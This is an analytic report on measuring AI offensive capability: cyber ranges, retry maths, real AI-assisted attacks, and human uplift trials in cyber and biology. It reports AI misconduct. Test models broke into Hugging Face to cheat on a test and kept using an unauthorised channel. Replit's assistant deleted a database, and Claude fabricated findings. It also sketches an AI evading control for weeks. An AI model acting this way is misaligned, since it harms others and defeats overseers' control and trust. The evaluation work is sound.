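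A failure on a range may also have little to do with the skill the range is meant to test. AISI's Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In the institute's earlier paper, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past three. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so, as AISI pointed out, the failure did not necessarily mean that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. About a month later, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so an inability claim based on the April failure would have been out of date within weeks. The Decoder notes that no other model had ever completed the range.

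### Zero Energy

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, removed one of the main reasons for discounting the April result. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports tests on this simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted route to compromise. Its builders had modelled the threats it might face and had its security design reviewed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) says that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

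GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An infrastructure problem unrelated to the test stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included for comparison, failed every time.

| Range | Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
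| The Last Ones | April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | April | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

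With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 74%, which is still far above any rate on the earlier ranges. But all the runs attacked the same network. They show that the models could consistently break into Zero Energy, but a different network with equally strong security might have withstood the attacks.

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

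AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the tests do not show what a member of the public could get the released versions to do. The results will matter more if models with downloadable weights reach the same level, because users can permanently remove the safeguards from those models, as AISI has warned.

Zero Energy also had no security team to investigate alarms or shut the agent out, and a misconfiguration gave the models a foothold inside the network that AISI had not intended. To the extent that the successful runs depended on that foothold, they are better evidence of what the models can do inside a secure network than of whether they can get in. An outside attacker might get a foothold another way, such as with a stolen password, but the test did not measure that extra step.

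### What was left of the case for discounting the ranges

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) attributes the two models' success on this simulated network to a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. Their success is hard to explain by an easy test alone, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer, failed every attempt on the same network. In April, when Mythos Preview succeeded on another network, a sceptic could reasonably say that it did so because AISI had built a weak network with a path through it. AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so the results don't show how Mythos Preview would have done there.

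In September, Irregular had judged that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's result seems to contradict the second judgment. Both could be right if Irregular's targets were better protected, if Irregular gave the model less room to work, or if the unintended foothold made a large difference on Zero Energy. Irregular's failed attempts are weaker evidence than AISI's successes, but the foothold narrows the difference.

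The remaining objection is that nobody was defending the network. It is serious, especially given the flat evasion scores, but narrower than the objection to The Last Ones. An assessor can still argue that a security team might stop the best models, but no longer that good passwords, updates and access controls alone would stop them.

OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability, set out in its Preparedness Framework, does not require the target to have a security team. A model can reach it in either of two ways. It can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model met this threshold.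 Constantin reports that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet it.

Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second route. The definition doesn't specify whether anyone is monitoring the targets, so a model can cross the threshold even if no one has tested it against live defenders. That seems sensible for a developer deciding on safeguards, because waiting for such a test would mean assuming in the meantime that every potential victim has a good security team.

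### When a benchmark runs out of room

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the strongest models from one another. Other cyber tests were already that easy. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that the company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so Slater has a commercial interest in the claim, but developers' results are consistent with it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities.

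The same model scored only 39.0% when OpenAI tested it on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym. The older vulnerabilities may have appeared in the model's training data, or the recent ones may simply be more difficult. Either way, the perfect score on the original ExploitBench overstated how well the model would do against newly discovered vulnerabilities. It also could not show how far the model had moved ahead of others already close to 100%.

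Irregular's network tasks had the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on them, only six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. This may be partly because errors accumulate over a long attack. An agent that gets each of 32 steps right 94% of the time, with no second chances, would complete all of them about 14% of the time (0.94³²). At 99% per step, it would complete them about 72% of the time. Agents can retry a step, so this only illustrates how a difference of a few points on short tasks can separate a model that usually fails at a long attack from one that usually succeeds.

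Zero Energy is now nearly saturated too. AISI could still use it to compare how quickly and cheaply models finish, as it did with the two Astra models, but success rates can't show whether later models improve on GPT-6.2 Astra, which already succeeds 100% of the time.

### What has happened in real networks

For much of 2026, the record of real attacks seemed to favour the sceptics. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* sets out one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. In early November, the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. But experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in step with the number of vulnerabilities software makers were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

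Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

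The simulated network in The Last Ones seems more realistic than its critics allowed. With neglected security and nobody watching, it is a poor model of a bank, but it may be a fair model of many organisations that attackers actually reach. Attackers who don't care which company pays them can also avoid the well-defended ones. Leaving defenders out of the simulation therefore overstates the danger to a well-run company more than the danger to the public as a whole.

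The attacks are much weaker evidence about models like GPT-6.2 Astra. Cheap open models can cause a rise in familiar attacks, but that rise doesn't show whether the strongest models could defeat good security in practice. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch doesn't show this either, because public users faced safeguards that can be switched off for AISI's testers. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in frontier models had changed the risk calculation for all organisations.

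### What live defenders would add

In April, AISI said that its future ranges would include software that detects attacks on individual machines, active monitoring, and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has the stronger network but no incident response. If AISI added a response, people would try to find the agent during the test, and AISI could measure how long the agent goes unnoticed, how far it gets before someone removes it, and whether it can get back in.

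Speed would matter much more in such a test. If GPT-6.2 Astra started at six on a Friday evening and took its median time of 15.4 hours, it would finish before ten on Saturday morning. GPT-6 Astra would not finish until Sunday lunchtime. On an undefended range, both runs count equally as successes, but a company whose security staff check the alarms on Saturday afternoon could stop only the slower one.

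A defended range would also need careful elicitation. Agents in The Last Ones had no reason to be quiet, so they may have been capable of more stealth than their noisy behaviour showed. Evaluators would have to tell the agent that detection ends the attack and give it enough attempts and tokens to work cautiously.

Defenders who know an attack is coming will probably watch more closely than a tired team on an ordinary night, which would make the agent look weaker than it is. Repeating the test with human teams would also be expensive. AISI could run more trials by ending each one automatically after a certain kind of alarm, but it would have to guess how quickly a real team would respond.

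Evaluators would also have to decide how much AI to give the defenders. Dave Chismon of the NCSC has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A simulation that lets an AI system disconnect any machine it flags as suspicious could therefore understate the danger to a hospital or power company that would never allow this.

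## Whether unreliable agents are less dangerous

One reassuring argument is that agents too erratic for ordinary work are also too erratic to do serious harm. An agent that deletes the wrong file or loses track of a refund will probably make similar mistakes during a cyberattack.

The argument that unreliable agents are less dangerous is partly right. An attack requires many of the same skills as office work, such as keeping track of a long task, noticing that a command has failed and coping with an unfamiliar system. It can also be harder, because someone may be trying to stop it. So an agent that often fails at ordinary work will probably also have a high failure rate on each attempt to do harm.

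But an attacker whose agent fails to get into a network can often just have it try again.

### A simple model of retrying

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. After a failure, there is a probability d that someone notices and ends the effort, for instance by shutting the intruder out or banning an account. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding on the first attempt is p, the chance of failing once and then succeeding is (1 − p)(1 − d)p, and so on. Adding up all these terms gives

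chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Success on one attempt (p) | Failures rarely end the effort (d = 0.05) | Half of failures end it (d = 0.5) | Every failure ends it (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 69% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 97% | 75% | 60% |

An agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts has about a 90% chance of eventually succeeding if failures rarely end the effort, and the effort takes three attempts on average. Doubling the agent's reliability to 60% raises that chance by only seven percentage points. If every failure ends the effort, the same improvement raises the chance of success by 30 points. Reliability therefore matters least to attackers who can fail without being stopped.

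Retrying can narrow the differences between models. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four models each attacked the same deliberately weak server 100 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and qwen2.5-coder in 25. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, and Claude's rate is too low because service outages cut short all 39 of its unsuccessful runs. Erdem did not measure detection, but if d were 0.05, the predicted rate of eventual success would be 99% for Gemini and 87% for qwen2.5-coder, a gap of 12 points instead of 60.

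Retrying does not help an agent that cannot do the task at all, because the formula gives zero when p is zero, so the reassuring argument is correct for such an agent. A small rise in p from zero can therefore matter more than a large rise later. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes such a change, based on research by the security company XBOW. In early 2026, cheaper models tended to get lost on long hacking tasks, so running them again did not help. By August, many of them could finish such tasks, and they cost so little that users could run them repeatedly until they outperformed more expensive models.

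A better version of the argument is that sloppiness makes an agent easier to catch. An agent that tries many wrong things before finding the right one may set off more alarms, so a low p may come with a high d. For example, a careful agent with p = 0.3 and d = 0.05 would have a 90% chance of eventually succeeding, while a sloppy agent with p = 0.1 and d = 0.2 would have a 36% chance.

### Where the model breaks down

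In the model, every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In practice failures often repeat, as they did in Li and colleagues' business tasks, and an attack that fails because a server is patched will still fail on the hundredth attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts against half its targets and never succeeds against the rest. Its average is still 30%, but with d at 0.05 it will eventually get into only about 48% of the targets, not 90%.

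The attacker also has to recognise a success. If an agent with p = 0.3 reports every real success but also claims success after 20% of its failures, about a third of its claims are false. These false claims hardly matter when the attacker can check them quickly, for example by trying a password, but they matter a lot when checking takes weeks.

Attempts may also be expensive. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.05, an attacker who can afford only two has a 50% chance of success. This model of repeated attempts also does not fit a task that has to run for weeks without interruption, where one lapse can undo all the earlier work and there may be no chance to start again.

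### An espionage campaign with an unreliable agent

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

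Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The hackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Most of the targets seem to have avoided a breach, since Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". If a handful means about five, the campaign breached about one target in six. Few companies would keep using an agent with that success rate for routine work. But the victims included major technology companies and government agencies, and a few breaches like those may well justify the effort for a spy service. The false claims slowed the hackers down without making the campaign fail.

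The campaign ended because Anthropic noticed the sustained activity and, over the following ten days, banned the accounts it identified. Much of the risk of detection therefore came from the AI developer rather than the victims, and one detection could disrupt attacks on every target at once. Hackers who run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers avoid that risk. Others make bans less effective by using other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys.

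Attackers did not need people to check the results for long. In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system produced and launched attacks on software whose makers had just released security fixes. Such an attack either gives access or doesn't, so software can check the result more easily than it can judge whether a stolen document is important. Google found that these tools left noisy traces but still succeeded. Traces that investigators find only after an attack do not lower its chance of success.

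### Many cheap attempts on many targets

An attacker who uses an agent against 10,000 organisations, with a 1% chance of breaking into each, will get into about 100 of them. This attacker hardly cares that the agent fails 99% of the time, or that it would keep failing against the same organisations, because there are always others to try.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a campaign that worked much like this. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with low to medium skill used commercial AI services to help get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. Some organisations owned several of the devices, so the number of victims was smaller. The attackers largely failed at anything beyond the simplest, most automated methods. Their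 own notes record repeated failures against systems that the owners had updated or closed off, after which they moved on to easier targets.

In this case people still ran much of the operation, and AI wrote the plans and tools. The cases in Anthropic's September report involve more autonomous agents. The French-speaking hacktivist with the stolen keys, who worked alone, targeted 42 political organisations, media outlets and related companies, and broke into at least 14. Another attacker found one method that worked and repeated it against roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. That attacker's software retested the agents' findings before adding them to a report, which removes many of the kind of false claims that had troubled the spies a year earlier.

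The same attacker also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Retrying is much less useful against a single well-protected target, since each attempt may fail for the same reason as the last. An organisation with good security can take some comfort from an agent's limits, but the agent's unreliability alone is not enough.

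Attackers can also make many of their mistakes in private. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used AI to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in. An attacker can have the agent rewrite faulty malware before any victim sees it, so d is close to zero at this stage unless the AI developer is watching. Mistakes inside a live network are riskier for the attacker. The study found that the use of AI inside networks was growing. It included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so its percentages may not hold for attackers in general.

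Even when most AI-written attacks fail, a few can work. After software makers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Attackers had to sort through them, but an attacker needs only one that works and can reuse it on every system that still lacks the fix.

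None of these cases gives a reliable estimate of p or d. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that, of the first five attacks with AI agents that Switzerland confirmed, four succeeded. That 80% is almost certainly higher than the true success rate, because a victim is more likely to investigate a break-in than a failed attempt. Anthropic likewise describes its published cases as the most notable ones, not typical misuse. The cases do show that agents that often fail have already taken part in successful attacks on a large scale.

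### A few costly physical attempts

Unreliability gives much more protection if each attempt needs materials, equipment and weeks of work. A person trying to make a biological weapon may be able to make only a few attempts, and each one could make a supplier suspicious or cause an accident that ends the project. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the attacker can make three attempts, and 30% of failures end the effort. The overall chance of success is then about 11%. It would be 51% if the attacker had unlimited attempts and only 5% of failures ended the effort.

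Failures in a laboratory are also harder to learn from than failures in software. A program usually returns an error message within seconds, but a failed experiment may take weeks and still leave a novice unsure whether the instructions, the materials or their own technique was at fault. An expert can often spot a bad instruction before trying it, so an agent's mistakes hinder novices, who most need its help, more than experts.

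The limited evidence fits this picture. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in another trial, where 153 people did laboratory work, help from mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task. Better protocols did not necessarily lead to better results in the laboratory, at least with those models.

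A well-equipped laboratory can get around low reliability by testing many options at once. In August 2026, researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked (about 5%), according to CSIS. Someone who could test only three of those designs, picked at random, would have had about a 15% chance of finding one that worked. With experts, specially trained models and extensive screening, the researchers could tolerate hundreds of failures. An assessor can therefore give more weight to unreliability when the concern is a lone novice rather than a state programme.

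Even when each novice is unlikely to succeed with an unreliable agent, the overall risk may be too high. If ten groups each had an independent 5% chance of causing a mass-casualty event, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40%. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider everyone who might use it, because an agent's errors protect the public less as more people try to cause harm.

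### Weeks of unsupervised operation

Some risk scenarios involve an AI system that works for weeks towards a goal nobody gave it, for example by running copies of itself outside its developer's control or quietly sabotaging research. Unreliability seems to offer the most protection in these scenarios. If an operation has 40 stages, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ends the operation, the agent finishes only 13% of the time.

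Most mistakes are not fatal, though. If the agent can retry a failed stage, and only 5% of failures lead someone to stop it, its chance of completing all 40 stages rises from 13% to 90%. If half of failures lead someone to stop it, the chance is 35%. The agent is equally reliable in all these cases, so the difference comes from what happens after a mistake.

Agents have become better at recovering without help. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude kept records that let the hackers resume an attack after an interruption, but people were still there to restart it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a later campaign in which agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours and troubleshot without an operator. Anthropic reports that some agents carried out intrusions for hours or days at a time with minimal supervision. It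 also found a group of 13 agents that collected public information on a fixed schedule with no person involved. Such a system can run for a long time, but each job is short, and the next one starts on schedule even if the last one failed. That is much easier than sustaining one secret operation for weeks while people are looking for it.

An effort may continue even after someone notices a failure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had discovered related misbehaviour weeks earlier because it caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the agents were soon communicating through an unauthorised channel again. Because OpenAI's response did not stop the agents for long, this discovery would not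 count towards d in the model.

Anyone who argues that an agent is too unreliable to cause this kind of harm therefore needs evidence that the developer would notice the agent's mistakes and respond effectively. With that evidence, the agent's unreliability does offer protection, because a long operation gives it many chances to make a mistake that exposes it. But the safety claim then rests on the developer's monitoring as well as the agent's limits, and Goemans and colleagues would class it as an argument from control rather than inability.

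### When unreliability is the hazard

When an agent has wide permissions, such as access to a company's live database or payment system, a failure can itself cause harm. The discussion so far has covered only cases where a failed attempt meant the harm did not happen. Replit's assistant was able to delete a database without any skill at cyberattacks, because it had permission to change the database and made one bad decision.

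An agent that handles 500 tasks a day and makes a destructive mistake once in 10,000 tasks will make one about every 20 days. Persistence can make this worse. Users want an agent that tries another approach when the first one fails, but each new approach is another opportunity to delete something or bypass a restriction.

The reassuring argument also treats reliability as a single quality, when an agent may be good at completing a task and bad at staying within its limits. The models that broke into Hugging Face were skilled enough to compromise another company's systems, and did so to cheat on a test. Lorica (2026) notes in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* that investigators reconstructed around 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days, and that most of the weaknesses in recent incidents were ordinary, such as accounts with too much access.

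An attacker's agent can make destructive mistakes too. A criminal might want only to copy a hospital's records, but an agent that misjudges a command could shut down the systems that staff use to treat patients. A more reliable agent would be better at stealing data but perhaps less likely to cause this kind of accident, so it is unclear whether it would do more or less harm overall.

Dangerous-capability tests rarely distinguish between harmless failures and damaging ones. An agent that gave up in all ten runs would score zero, and so would an agent that wiped the target machine in all ten. Assessors could record what the agent changed or damaged in each failed run, and a company could use that record to decide which systems the agent should be able to access.

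## People working with agents

In most autonomy tests, an agent works on a task without human help. In both misuse and ordinary work, a person usually chooses the goal, checks some of the results and steps in at the hard points. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, people spent minutes reviewing what Claude had spent hours doing. An agent's solo score may underestimate what the two can do together if the person repairs its mistakes, or overestimate it if the person misdirects the agent or cannot use what it produces.

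Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers usually measure it with a randomized trial, giving the AI to a randomly chosen group of participants. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) points out that the word is a little misleading, because some trials find that AI makes people perform worse.

### Five groups, and what each missing one hides

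A full comparison needs five groups: novices without AI, novices with the agent, experts without AI, experts with the agent, and the agent alone. Few studies include more than two or three.

If a study has no group working without AI, assessors can't tell whether a success depended on the agent, because a search engine might have been enough. If no one tests the agent alone, a failure by assisted novices could mean either that the agent can't do the task or that the novices didn't use it well. If the study tests only the agent alone, assessors can't tell how its score would change with a person involved. They also need to test both experts and novices with the agent, to learn how much it helps a skilled attacker and whether it increases the number of people who could do harm.

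Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Working alone, the agent succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If a person notices and fixes half of its mistakes, each step ends up right 95% of the time, and they succeed 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

A more skilled person adds more. A novice who repairs one mistake in ten raises the completion rate only to 39%, while an expert who repairs eight in ten raises it to 82%. But the novice may get far more uplift. Someone who gets each step right half the time without AI would finish about once in a thousand attempts, so reaching 39% is a very large increase, and nearly all of it comes from the agent.

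People also break things that were working. Let p be the agent's success rate on a step, r the share of its mistakes that the person repairs, and s the share of its correct steps that the person spoils by overruling them. The success rate per step is then

q = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r.

Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p = 0.9, and a person fixes a share r = 0.5 of its mistakes. The task then succeeds 60% of the time. If the person also spoils one correct step in twenty, the success rate falls to 37%, and if they spoil one in ten, it falls to 22%, well below the 35% the agent achieves alone. Correct steps outnumber mistakes nine to one, so spoiling even a small share of them cancels many repairs. As agents improve, the person can spoil fewer correct steps before doing net harm. The limit is about 5.6% of correct steps at p = 0.9, but about 0.5% at p = 0.99.

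Trusting an agent too much also makes people less likely to finish a task. An expert who would get 95% of the steps right by hand, and so finish 60% of the time, finishes only 35% of the time if they accept everything the agent produces.

Careful checking avoids that but takes time. Suppose each step takes the expert an hour by hand. With the agent, the expert spends 10 minutes on the request, 45 minutes on checking, and an hour redoing the one step in twenty where a check finds a mistake. That averages 58 minutes a step, a saving of only two minutes. With five more minutes of checking per step, the expert would be slower than working by hand.

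### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on biology, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Participants received no technical instruction, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

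The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

This is weak evidence that the chatbots were useless, because the trial had little chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the observed success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

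The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Because so few people had finished, the researchers added a pooled analysis, which gave a typical gain of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. With this many comparisons, one significant result could easily be luck, but the consistency across steps is harder to explain that way.

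The problem seems to have been partly that the models gave bad advice and partly that the novices failed to get good advice. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, but 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to look at. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier users of AI did no better at cell culture than light users, so using it more might not have helped.

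The trial had no experts and no test of the models alone. Chatbots cannot do physical lab work, but the researchers could have scored their written plans and troubleshooting on the same tasks. This would have helped to distinguish bad advice from good advice that participants didn't use.

The models are also old. Participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 for most of the trial, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models. In late 2026, it is mainly evidence about how much a strong benchmark score can overstate a model's help with lab work.

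Models of the same generation helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covered four of the five groups, all but experts with AI. Novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks rose from about 5% to just over 17% when they could use several models. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy rose a little more than threefold. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

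The models alone often scored even higher than the novices they assisted. On a molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 25%, experts 33%, and the best model by itself 49%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This matters for misuse because deferring is easy to learn. An assessor who took 25% as the most a novice could score would be assuming that no would-be attacker simply copies the model's answer.

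Assisted novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, by 28% to 21%. But a few participants had found some of the questions online, so this is weak evidence that people improve on the models' results on this test.

Uplift can also go undetected when the comparison group already has help that a model could have provided. On one long virology task, every participant received the key published paper, though finding it was much of what a model could have contributed. Participants with AI scored slightly lower than those without (53% against 58%).

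*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports Amazon's own uplift study, run before a release. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. One group planned without the model, another planned with it, and a third planned without it on one day and revised with it on the next. This design separates help in making a plan from help in improving one. The study confirmed material uplift in only one of the four domains, although assisted plans in the others sometimes reached expert quality by one measure.

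No group revised its plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could come partly from the extra day rather than the model. The study also graded only plans, not laboratory work.

### The cyber trial and its missing agent

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave hacking challenges to 157 people, both novices and more technical users. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

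Nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical users, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Most of the novices' gain came on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices enough basic skill and motivation to get started without making them much better at the rest. Half of the people with AI ran into refusals, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. The biology trial had removed some safeguards.

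In June 2026, four weeks after this trial came out, RAND published a test of an AI agent, which the trial had left out. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, using plain requests that needed no knowledge of hacking. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and a person intervened only when a process hung. The earlier trial alone would suggest that AI did not put difficult attacks within reach of amateurs.

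The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether the people in the trial had been holding the AI back. The agent used newer models, and it could run commands itself, while the participants had to carry out a chatbot's suggestions by hand. If RAND had also run the 2025 models as agents, comparing those runs with the 2026 ones would show how much of the difference in results came from better models. The safest conclusion is that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what almost nobody in the trial could, so the trial's null result no longer supports the claim that novices can't do it.

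It is unclear whether agents help experts more than novices. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a hacking contest in which agents helped experienced teams most, but the organiser did not choose at random which teams used them.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known case of AI making skilled people slower. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers brought 246 tasks of their own, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, usually a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

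"Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Since experienced people can misjudge the effect on their own work this badly, assessors should be wary of any uplift estimate that comes from asking users.

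Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits the figure was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on how long tasks took.

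METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks AI would help most were dropping out of the study. More developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, for fear of being told not to use AI.

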